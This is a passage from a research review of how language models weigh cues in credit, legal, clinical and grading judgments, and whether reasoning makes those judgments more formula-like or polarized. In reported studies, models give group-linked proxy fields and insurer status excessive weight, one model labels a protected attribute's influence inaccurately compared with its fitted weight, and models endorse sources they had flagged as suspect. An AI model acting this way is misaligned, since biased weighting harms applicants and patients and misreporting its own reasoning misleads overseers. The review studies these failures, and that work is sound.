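The measure of accuracy was achievement, r_a, and the true values came from a different source for each task.

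| Task | Source of the true values | Engineers who did better with films or graphs than with their formula | Formulas containing mistakes | Median correlation between faulty and corrected formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Judgments by 91 citizens | 3 of 21 | 8 | .997 |
| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 11 of 21 | 7 | .715 |
| Capacity | The official *Highway Capacity Manual* | 11 of 20 | 9 | .668 |

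Hammond and colleagues conclude that analysis, as people practise it, does not set an upper limit on accuracy, and that intuition often beats it. The first claim is sound, but the counts make the second look stronger than it is, because each engineer had two chances to beat his formula, once with the films and once with the graphs. If all three methods were equally good, one of the other two would beat the formula by chance for two-thirds of the engineers, or about 14 of 21. The formulas were beaten slightly less often than that on safety and capacity, and far less often on beauty.

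Some engineers became more consistent but lost the benefit through clerical errors. One of them started by giving each of his ten safety cues a weight of .10. He then raised the important ones to .12 and meant to lower the minor ones to .08, but wrote .8 instead. The minor cues therefore dominated his formula, and its answers correlated only .07 with the accident rates. They were wrong by 44 points on average, on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32.

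Another engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula. Its answers correlated −.57 with the true capacities, the worst result on that task. With that sign and a smaller mistake corrected, the correlation would have been .88, the best result. No measure of consistency will reveal a misplaced sign, because it distorts the judgments of all forty roads in the same way, whereas a lapse of attention during a film affects the judgment of only one.

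The mistakes hardly mattered for beauty because most of those formulas were simple. None of the engineers had ever tried to calculate how beautiful a road is, and 15 of the 21 could only think to "add up the factors". Only four wrote a plain weighted sum for safety, and four for capacity. The extra complexity may not have been worth the risk of mistakes, since a weighted sum of the nine capacity cues accounts for 95% of the variation in the manual's figures, even though the manual doesn't use one.

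The beauty formulas also succeeded because the citizens' judgments were close to a weighted sum. Hammond's theory would predict this, because it holds that intuition works roughly like a weighted average, while analysis uses rules made for the particular task. An engineer who watched a film probably added up the factors too, without knowing it and with some random variation. Writing the sum down removed the variation, much as Goldberg's fitted weights did for his psychologists. For beauty, then, deliberation seems to have made the engineers apply their usual rule more consistently, without giving them a new one.

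A further comparison supports this reading. It uses G, the matching term of the lens model, which removes the effect of mistakes from the formulas and the effect of inconsistency from the judgments of films and graphs. By this measure, 14 of 21 engineers did better with films or graphs than with their formula for beauty, 12 of 21 for safety and 12 of 20 for capacity, which is close to what chance alone would produce. The engineers seem to have used about as much knowledge of roads in writing formulas as in judging films or graphs.

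Six of the engineers thought aloud while they wrote their formulas, and three others received detailed guidance on each step. Neither group differed significantly in accuracy from the 12 who worked without interference. Ericsson and Simon would predict this result for thinking aloud, but with groups this small, only a large difference would have been significant.

The engineers and the face raters all had to put their judgment into words, but each engineer did so only once per task. He wrote a formula, which kept his weights the same for every road, even when they were a mistake. The face raters looked for reasons again with every face, and could mention the nose for one and the mouth for another. Giving reasons case by case made their weighting less regular, though Hodges's students became less sensitive to an irrelevant order.

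## Do models weigh cues more by formula when they reason?

A language model that reasons could use the same weights for every loan applicant, like the highway engineers, or find new ones for each applicant, like the face raters. But some models can't become much more formula-like, because a simple scorecard already predicts most of their decisions.

### Credit applicants and court cases

The clearest example is the credit decisions that Weller and Barkett collected. Five models read files with 20 cues, such as loan length and employment, and rated each applicant a good or bad risk. The logistic regression fitted to each model's ratings works like a scorecard. It adds up a fixed number of points for each value of a cue, such as owning or renting a home.

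Weller and Barkett measured the fit by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorecard ranks a random applicant the model approved above a random one it rejected. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect fit gives 1. On held-out applicants, the scorecards for the five models reached .91 to .94. A scorecard fitted to the bank's own past ratings of the same applicants reached only .78, perhaps because the bank's staff knew things that weren't in the file.

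The models' scorecards were very different from the bank's. Weller and Barkett compared sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets are proportional, 0 if unrelated and −1 if exactly opposed. When the cues are uncorrelated and on a common scale, this similarity equals G, the matching term of the lens equation.

| Model | AUC of its scorecard | Ratings that matched the bank's | Cosine with the bank's weights | Cosine after reading the bank's weights |
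|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .91 | 53.5% | .06 | .06 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | .93 | 52.5% | .03 | .12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | .94 | 48.8% | −.04 | .08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .93 | 48.3% | −.03 | .21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | .94 | 44.2% | −.25 | −.06 |

Random guessing would have matched the bank 50% of the time, and the bank's own scorecard did so 71.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was the most predictable of the five models and the least accurate.

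The models did much better on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The cues were 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether the proceedings had taken too long. Across ten models, the cosine between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini, which had also coded the features. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted how close a model's weights would be to the court's. Models with closer weights agreed with more of the court's decisions, with a correlation of .85 across all models and prompts.

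In both domains, Weller and Barkett also wrote the organisation's weights into the prompt in words, describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. In the court cases, this helped the models that had started far from the court. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −.21 to about .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −.06 to about .63. The models that were already close barely changed. In a further condition, the researchers told each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku again improved, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at .84, fell by .35.

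The bank's weights had much less effect, as the last column of the table shows. The models did give more weight to the cues that the bank had relied on. The share of their total weight on the applicant's checking account rose from .18 to .35, and the share on loan duration rose from .06 to .18. But these shares don't measure whether a cue counted for or against the applicant. A model can give a cue more weight and still count it in the opposite direction from the bank, which may be why the cosines stayed near zero.

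The models didn't adopt the bank's weight on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a cue with a share of .13 in the bank's ratings. After they read the bank's weights, the cue's share in their own ratings fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth. Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to using a protected attribute, though they can't rule out that models are bad at adopting someone else's policy. Some of the fall may also be arithmetic, because the shares add up to a fixed total and the checking account's share rose.

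The models also labelled how heavily each cue counted in each case, and Claude labelled foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases. Whether that label was accurate depends on which of Claude's fitted weights it is compared with. Without guidance, Claude gave the cue a fitted share of .15, slightly above the bank's, so "high" might be a fair description. After Claude read the bank's weights, the share was only .03, which makes the label plainly wrong.

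Weller and Barkett show that a model's credit ratings can be highly formula-like. They report no comparison of the same models with and without reasoning, so their results don't show whether a chain of thought makes the ratings more formula-like.

### When no formula fits

Other judgments from tables of cues are much harder to reproduce. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labeled cases and asked it to label new ones. They compared its answers with those of 252 versions of standard statistical methods trained on the same cases.

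With two cues, simple methods reproduced up to 91.6% of Claude's answers. The best of them labelled each new case according to the most similar known cases, not by a weighted sum. A loan officer would be doing the same if she approved an applicant because the three most similar past borrowers had all repaid. This is still a fixed rule, so Claude's judgments were formula-like in the broad sense, but a regression could describe them very inaccurately.

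With more cues, none of the 252 versions matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers. Claude also became less accurate as Garnelo and Czarnecki added columns, while the eight standard methods they also ran held steady or improved. From about 16 columns on, Claude did no better on most datasets than someone who always gives the most common label. When one column contained the answer, Claude found it among as many as 60 others and copied it, so the difficulty lay in combining the columns rather than reading the table.

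Claude could still have been following a formula despite the low agreement if it answered many cases at random, because no method could predict those answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki added noise to each method, which improved agreement by less than one percentage point. But added noise can only imitate a drift towards the most common label. It can't match individual random answers, and detecting those requires repeated answers to the same cases.

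The credit models read cues with familiar names and needed no examples, so they could apply whatever associations about borrowers they had learned in training, while Claude had to work out the weights from the examples. A high AUC in the credit task may therefore reflect those associations more than an ability to form a policy. Reasoning could affect applying learned associations differently from forming a policy.

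### Judges without explanations

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared such judgments with and without written explanations. They collected 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen models judged every pair of answers to a question twice, with the order reversed the second time.

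A judge that scores each answer by a fixed formula will pass two tests. It will prefer the same answer whichever order the two are shown in, and its preferences will never run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Passing both tests doesn't show that the formula is sensible, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also pass.

Feng and colleagues first asked the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict, and then to give only the verdict. They used an easy set, in which models of very different ability had written the six answers, and a hard set, in which a single model had written all six. The table shows, for five of the thirteen models, the percentage of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

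| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 models became less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 did on the hard set. Most of the differences are too large to be chance, since two models that were run ten times gave almost identical results each time. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need to explain their judgments and stronger ones don't. The results for Llama and Qwen3-30B fit that, but GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on the hard set and improved when it stopped explaining.

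The comparison also understates the effect of reasoning for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, both among the thirteen, are reasoning models, so they may still write a chain of thought when told to output only a verdict. A cleaner comparison used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. It was more consistent on high than on low, though Feng and colleagues call the gain minor.

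A third test measures more directly whether each answer has its own score. Feng and colleagues had the models score each answer separately and checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison. Any fixed formula would guarantee this. When explanations were removed, the two methods agreed less often for 9 of the 13 models on the easy set, but more often for 9 of the 13 on the hard set. For DeepSeek-V3, agreement on the hard set rose from 20% to 30%. Such rates are below the 50% expected by chance with two options, probably because the separate scores often tied.

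These mixed results make sense if an explanation has two effects. It can make a judge look at both answers properly, which would help when one is clearly better. When the answers are nearly equal, it can also lead the judge to emphasise whatever distinguishes that particular pair, so the same answer can win one comparison for its detail and lose the next for being long-winded. Feng and colleagues call such shifting standards "situational preference".

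To test this idea, they had the model write down its criteria once for each question and then use them for every pair of answers. On the hard set, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This improved consistency more than deeper reasoning did. The result also fits the contrast between the engineers and the face raters.

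Adding debate didn't have the same effect. In one experiment, several copies of a model took on different roles and debated each pair before a verdict. With debate, conflicting verdicts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set. For Qwen3-30B, conflicting verdicts rose on the easy set but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on the hard set.

Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the pairs, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. Their judgments conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Several models were more consistent, but the students' figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared with itself.

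None of these measures shows how the model weighs each cue, so we can't use them to determine whether reasoning gives it better criteria or fewer slips in applying them. To find out, one could give gpt-oss-120b the same loan files at all three reasoning settings and fit weights to each set of answers. The test would also work with gambles, where the formula is known in advance. A 40% chance of €100 has an expected value of €40, so a model that follows expected value would choose it over a certain €35. If reasoning makes choices more formula-like, they should move closer to those expected value predicts, not just become easier to predict.

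### Noticing a bad number

Writing about a cue could change how much weight a model gives it, especially if the model identifies the cue as worthless. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested something close to this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They had six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps, and then give their own estimate.

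Pradhan and Goley varied how one of the sources presented its figure, and how many of the others agreed with it. They calculated the weight that this source received as follows:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the other sources average 82% and an analyst says 49%. A model that answers 82% gives the analyst a weight of 0, one that answers 49% gives a weight of 1, and one that answers 65.5% gives a weight of .5.

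In one version, the analyst described a sound method and gave valid statistics. In another, the method was the same but the statistics were impossible. The analyst reported a margin of error only 0.06 percentage points wide from end to end for a sample of 2,400 customers, which should give about 3.5. Across all scenarios, the models gave nearly the same weight to both versions when the analyst disagreed with all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a weight of .68 with valid statistics and .67 with impossible ones. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4, which gave .58 and .48.

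When the models reviewed the customer claim by itself, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but they mentioned it much less often in the chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29.4% of its chains of thought and still endorsed the source in 48% of those. Opus questioned it in 15.4% and still endorsed the source in 65% of those. In one example, Sonnet called the interval suspicious, decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway, and settled on 52 to 55%. With the others at about 82% and the analyst at 49%, that implies a weight of .8 to .9 on the analyst.

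Reasoning did sometimes matter, since Sonnet noticed the problem and withheld its endorsement in about 15% of its runs. But a model can point out a flaw while reasoning and still not account for it in its answer. In the two other scenarios, on advertising and disease, the impossible statistics were harder to spot, and the models rarely questioned them.

Pradhan and Goley found a similar pattern in the internal states of two open models. They trained simple classifiers on these states to detect whether a source's method was sound and whether its numbers were valid. Before the chain of thought, the classifiers could tell a sound method from an unsuitable one, even in a scenario they hadn't been trained on, but they did so less well afterward. They could hardly detect valid numbers before the chain of thought, and the written reasoning didn't change that, although they could detect them when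 the model reviewed a claim in isolation.

Telling the models exactly which checks to run changed the weight they gave to valid statistics as well as impossible ones. With a checklist, Opus reduced the weight of the source with impossible statistics by .39, but also reduced the weight of the one with valid statistics by .18. Pradhan and Goley describe this as blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, which reduced the first weight by .22 and the second by only .04. Two of the open models gave both sources more weight with the checklist.

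The estimates also were not a plain weighted sum, because the effect of describing a method depended on how many other sources took the same position. A regression with fixed weights for a sound method and for each agreeing source would not capture this interaction.

### Fixed weights that are wrong

A model can also give a cue a steady weight that has little to do with the evidence. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) generated pairs of artificial patients and asked four models which patient in each pair should come first. Some fields always predicted how ill a patient was, while others, the proxies, differed between two hidden groups, much as neighbourhood may differ with race. Wu and Xiao set how strongly the proxies predicted illness severity, so they knew the correct weight.

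To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group. They then calculated the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that patient. For comparison, they fitted a regression to the same 80 labelled examples given to the models in their prompt.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, while the models' average reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more and more informative, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For every point it rose, the reliance of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of only 0.05 points. GPT-5.6 Terra's reliance rose more when Wu and Xiao measured it repeatedly, but still by only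 0.28 points.

DeepSeek relied on the proxies about equally whether or not they were informative. Its reliance was 24 points when they were useless and 21 when the correct reliance was 23, so the second case alone would have suggested that the model weighed the evidence well. Accuracy wouldn't have shown the problem either. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points as the proxies became informative, but 12 of those points came from the change in which patients were really more ill, and would have appeared even if Qwen's choices had stayed the same.

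The same weights were much less steady when the presentation changed. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four categories and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary letter codes. Qwen's reliance on the proxies was 27 points with the levels and 10 with the codes, and Claude's was 9 and about −2. Apparently, when labels look like steps on a scale, models treat higher ones as more serious. In prompts without examples, Claude's reliance was also 21 points lower when useless fields had names related to neighbourhood and occupation than when the same values had medical-sounding names.

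On real hospital records, Claude gave too much weight to a cue that deserved some. Under Wu and Xiao's rule, changing a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes, should have moved the choice by 10 points, but it moved Claude's choice by 40.

Laubrock found that some weights even point in the wrong direction when models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In one set of 300 chat messages, he measured 34 properties of each text, such as word length and the number of adjectives. He then calculated G, the match between the weights that predict authorship and those that predict a model's answers. G was −.61 for Qwen3 8B and −.58 for Gemma 3 12B. People used more long words and adjectives in these messages than the AI did, but Gemma treated both as signs of AI. Human readers in a separate experiment had recognised the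 messages fairly well, so the task was possible.

The same problem appeared in a milder form when the models had to distinguish hotel reviews by real guests from reviews by people paid to invent a stay. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, all the models Laubrock analysed treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, though length and detail had almost no relation to the truth. They ignored the most useful single cue, which was how often the writer said "I" or "my".

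Laubrock also created a misplaced formula on purpose by fine-tuning the model OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI writing. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but did worse than chance on the chat messages. The cues that distinguish AI from human writing in the news point the other way in those chats, and the model's answers to individual messages closely followed the pattern it had learned from the news (a correlation of .68, against .04 after training with random labels).

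Laubrock's results all come from direct answers, which he read off the probabilities of the next word. Reasoning might lead a model to reconsider whether long words suggest an AI. But if reasoning only made the model apply its existing weights more consistently, the lens equation predicts worse judgments. With Qwen3's G of −.61, an environmental predictability of .40 and nothing gained from cues outside the formula, raising linear consistency from .5 to .8 would move the correlation with the truth from −.12 to −.20.

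## Does reasoning turn a graded judgment into a verdict?

The next-word probabilities that Laubrock used are graded. A model answering directly can give 60% to "human" and 40% to "AI", and those percentages shift a little when the text changes a little. A weighted sum also changes gradually. In the loan example, one more point of income raises an applicant's score by 0.5, whatever the score was before. When a model reasons first, it often puts nearly all the probability on one answer, even when its direct answer would have been close.

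### How a written conclusion fixes the answer

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a hospital patient will die. It first writes a few paragraphs about the patient's measurements and concludes that death is likely. The model can still use the measurements when it answers, but "no" would be an odd answer after that conclusion. The probability of "yes" is therefore close to 1, whether the measurements were alarming or only slightly worrying.

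The model could have written other paragraphs, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Its overall probability of giving an answer is an average over everything it might have written:

P(answer | case) = Σ P(reasoning | case) × P(answer | case, reasoning)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular text about this case, and the second is the chance that it gives the answer after writing that text. A single run contains only one text. If the second factor is always close to 0 or 1, any gradation must come from the first, which determines how often the model writes a text that leads to "yes".

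In a hypothetical example, a model answering directly gives patients A, B and C risks of death of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. When it reasons first, it concludes in 40% of runs that A will die, in 50% that B will, and in 60% that C will. Its answer then matches its conclusion with probability 0.999.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One reasoned run | .001 or .999 | .001 or .999 | .001 or .999 |
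| Average of very many runs | about 0.4 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |

With one run per patient, C scores higher than A only 36% of the time. A scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie the other 48%. With ten runs per patient, C's average is higher than A's 76% of the time, and with a hundred runs it almost always is.

The averages match the direct estimates only because of the assumption about how often the reasoning concludes that each patient will die. If the model always argued for the likelier outcome, it would conclude in every run that A will survive and C will die. Averaging the runs could not then distinguish A's risk of 0.4 from a risk of 0.1. Whether averaging preserves the gradation therefore depends on how much the conclusions vary from run to run.

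### Risk polarization in hospital patients

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call the shift of risk scores towards the extremes when a model reasons before scoring "risk polarization". They gave two models the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients and asked whether each patient would die in hospital. The risk score was the probability of the answer token that stood for death.

The probability of the answer each model favoured ranged from about .5 to 1 when the models answered directly, but clustered close to 1 when they reasoned first. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest value for any patient was .9998. A doctor can't use scores this close together to decide which of the flagged patients to see first.

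Jang and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the reasoning. One is an early verdict, where the text states the outcome just before the answer. This happened in 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's texts and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The other is one-sided evidence. In one example, gpt-oss-120b wrote several texts about the same patient. One listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival.

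Early verdicts can't be the whole explanation. More than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's texts had no early verdict, yet every patient's score was at least as extreme as .9998. A list of evidence that all supports one answer is apparently enough to determine the model's judgment.

To test the effect of one-sided reasoning, Jang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to weigh the evidence for both survival and death. They ran each patient ten times and took the share of runs that predicted death as the risk. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual death rate among patients with similar predictions. The error fell from 24 to 21 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b but barely changed for Qwen3-14B (58 before, 57 or 58 after). The ranking of patients by predicted risk hardly changed.

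Only about 13% of the patients in this dataset died, so a gap of 58 points means Qwen3-14B predicted death for many survivors. More runs would not have corrected this, because averaging removes random variation between runs but not any error they share.

Jang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to avoid both problems. It writes one rationale for survival and one for death, then answers without a summary or verdict in between. The model first learns to imitate rationales from a larger model, which had to assume one outcome and cite only the evidence for it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for giving higher scores to patients who died than to patients who survived.

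The table compares versions of the model on another set of about 12,000 intensive-care patients. The AUC here measures how well the scores rank patients who died above survivors. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged patients who died, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

| What the model learned to write | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | .864 | .534 |
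| One rationale, then the answer (average of ten runs) | .838 | .431 |
| A rationale for each outcome, then the answer | .869 | .564 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | .873 | .590 |

One-sided reasoning did worse than no reasoning, even after averaging. But the comparison is harsh on one-sided reasoning, because its training rationales always argued for the patient's actual outcome. The model could learn to copy its answer from the direction of the argument, which almost guarantees polarization.

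Before reinforcement learning, the version with two rationales had only a slightly higher AUC than the one that gave direct answers, and the difference is within the normal variation between training runs. Its main advantage is that the model can explain itself without ranking patients worse. Examining both outcomes without stating a verdict left room for a graded score, but the score became accurate mostly through a second stage of training, in which the model also learned from the patients' actual outcomes. Across five datasets, the average calibration error was 18 points after the first stage and 4 points after the second.

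### Judges that give marks

The same narrowing appears when models grade other models' answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models from 2024 score answers from 1 to 9, with or without writing a brief explanation first. A model assigns a probability to each of the nine scores. Its judgment can be either the most likely score or the average of all nine, weighted by probability.

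Suppose a model gives one answer a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, and gives another a 7 with 60% and a 6 with 40%. The answers tie on their most likely mark, which is 7 for both, but the first has the higher mean, 7.4 against 6.6. The mean, which weights each mark by its probability, captures this small preference, but the preference is lost if an explanation moves all the probability to 7 for both answers.

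Explanations did narrow the distributions of marks. The standard deviation fell from 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues then checked how often the better of two answers got the higher mark, counting a tie as half right. The table shows the percentages on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Judge | Most likely mark, explained | Most likely mark, direct | Mean mark, explained | Mean mark, direct |
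|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

The mean mark was more accurate than the most likely mark for every judge, with or without explanations. Dropping the explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the mean but only 1.4 for the most likely mark. This difference suggests that the explanations mostly removed fine distinctions, because worse opinions should have lowered both accuracies about equally. For GPT-4o, though, the explanations lowered accuracy very little.

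Each judge wrote only one explanation per answer, always choosing the most likely token. The experiment therefore covers a single term of the sum in the formula and can't show whether averaging over many explanations would have restored the spread.

### When only the verdict counts

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also uses RewardBench and comes to the opposite conclusion. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models saw both answers and chose the better one. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-4B, in all four categories.

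| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to mislead Qwen3-4B by swapping the two answers, padding the worse one with extra words, or adding a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. Its verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without.

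The two results are compatible because the judges did different tasks. Wang and colleagues compared separate marks for the two answers, so a difference of a tenth of a point could decide which one won. Jayarao and colleagues counted only the model's choice, so a probability of .51 for the better answer counted the same as .999. Polarization can't reduce accuracy on this measure unless it also switches the model's choice to the worse answer. Reasoning also lets the model check a proof or a program for mistakes, which probably accounts for much of the gain on the reasoning problems.

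Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked their judges to choose between two answers without scoring them. In this setup, explanations helped the three smaller models. Counting only its most likely choice, Llama's accuracy was 68.9% with explanations and 58.9% without them. GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate without them. The type of reasoning may matter too, since the Qwen3 models had learned to reason at length and Wang's judges wrote only a brief explanation.

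On the safety questions, Qwen3-4B did better with a written list of criteria and no reasoning (95.3%) than with reasoning (87.7%). This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that fixed criteria made judges more consistent.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, observed both effects on the same task, detecting unsafe text. Reasoning generally made their models more accurate when they flagged every text with a probability above .5 of being unsafe. But a company running such a filter may want to flag no more than 1% of harmless text. With the threshold raised to meet that limit, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

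A stricter threshold helps if the mistakes have lower scores than the correct detections. After reasoning, the mistakes had extreme scores too. Chegini and colleagues tracked this change by stopping the reasoning after each token and measuring the answer's probability. For one harmless input, the model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning.

### Hidden or lost?

Search engines are a good test of whether averaging restores the gradation, because they have to rank passages, not just accept or reject them. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same examples, one to judge passages directly and the other to reason first. For a question about treating a jammed finger, the reasoning model called a passage "somewhat relevant", concluded that the answer was "true", and gave the passage a relevance score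 of .999. The direct model gave it .374.

They then averaged the reasoning model's scores over eight runs. They also tried replacing its reasoning with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking. The table shows ranking quality on two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top.

| Model and method | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 62.4 | 31.0 |
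| Trained to reason, one run | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, average of eight runs | 59.2 | 30.7 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning replaced | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Averaging scores across runs moved a fifth of them away from the extremes. On BRIGHT, whose questions are harder, it closed almost the whole gap to the direct model, which means that much of the gradation was still present across runs. On MS MARCO, it closed about a third of the gap. The jammed-finger passage still scored .877 after averaging, which suggests that reasoning can also move a judgment in one direction. Replacing the reasoning worked about as well as averaging, so the model could still give graded scores after learning to reason.

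In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model can lose its graded score within a single run. They trained Qwen3-8B to write its verdict on a passage, then a rationale, and then the same verdict again. On one benchmark, rankings based on the probabilities at the first verdict scored 72.7, compared with 68.2 for rankings based on those at the second. Chen and colleagues argue that the written text is a bottleneck because words can't carry all the detail in the model's internal states.

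That argument is weaker than it looks. In the formula, the answer depends on the case as well as the reasoning, and the model can still read the passage when it gives its second verdict. It has also already given its first verdict, so it may be repeating that. The experiment does show that the model had a finer-grained judgment before it wrote the rationale than it expressed afterwards.

There is also evidence that some of the model's own preferences persist even when reasoning leads it to a verdict. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and they disagreed about many of the pairs. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written.

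On one set of sentences, the source of the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 13% of the variation in how well the models' ranking of all three options matched the human ranking. The model that read the reasoning accounted for 71% of the variation in that match. The reasoning determined which option won, but the order of the others depended mainly on the model reading it. The source's share of the variation in accuracy rose mostly late, from 18% after seven-tenths of the reasoning to 65% after nine-tenths and 99% at the end, where the conclusion usually appears. A yes-or-no question has only one losing option, which leaves no order among the rest to measure.

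On balance, polarization mostly hides the weighting in a single run, but averaging across runs doesn't always recover the model's direct judgment. None of these experiments fitted cue weights to the averaged answers, so they don't show whether the averages reflect the same weights as the direct judgments.

Anyone fitting weights to a model's judgments has to account for all-or-nothing verdicts. Suppose a weighted sum gives patients risks of death spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance that a reasoned run predicts death equals the patient's risk. Single verdicts then correlate only .58 with the sum, although the model follows it perfectly on average. The average of ten verdicts per patient correlates .91.

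A remedy that takes less computation is to ask for a percentage instead of a verdict. Jang and colleagues found that it took about 30 runs before averaged yes-or-no answers ranked patients better than a single stated percentage. But stated percentages are coarse. Even without reasoning, seven values made up three-quarters of gpt-oss-120b's estimates, and patients given the same value can't be ranked against each other.

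## Where does reasoning lower a model's accuracy, as it does people's?

Averaging several runs can restore much of the gradation that a single chain of thought removes, but it can't help when most of the runs reach the wrong answer. On some tasks, models are less accurate when they reason than when they answer immediately. The best-known examples come from earlier experiments in which thinking made people do worse.

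Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six such experiments for language models and tested models of that year with and without a chain of thought. They expected reasoning to lower accuracy on three tasks: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden scheme, recognising faces, and learning labels that have exceptions. They thought language was a poor tool for these tasks, for models as well as people. They expected less harm on the other three, where they attributed people's difficulties to traits that models don't share, such as a short memory.

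In this table, each comparison is one model on one version of a task.

| Task | Comparisons | Worse with reasoning | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 9 | 8 | −36.3 to +1.8 points |
| Faces | 6 | 6 | −14.4 to −2.0 points |
| Labels with exceptions | 3 | 3 | 3.1 to 9.6 more rounds of practice |
| Contradictions | 15 | 5 | −7.5 to +42.9 points |
| Water levels | 5 | 3 | −8 to +2 points |
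| Apartments | 12 | 5 | −39 to +15 points |

### Strings of letters

In the human version of the first task, people study strings such as FDXDC and DGUMQR. The strings come from an artificial grammar, a network of points joined by arrows labeled with letters. Any route along the arrows from start to finish spells a valid string. Afterwards, people can tell valid strings from invalid ones, though they can't explain how. Fallshore and Schooler found in 1993 that people did worse if they had to put their thinking into words. Some studies have found that telling people to look for rules also lowers their accuracy, but others haven't.

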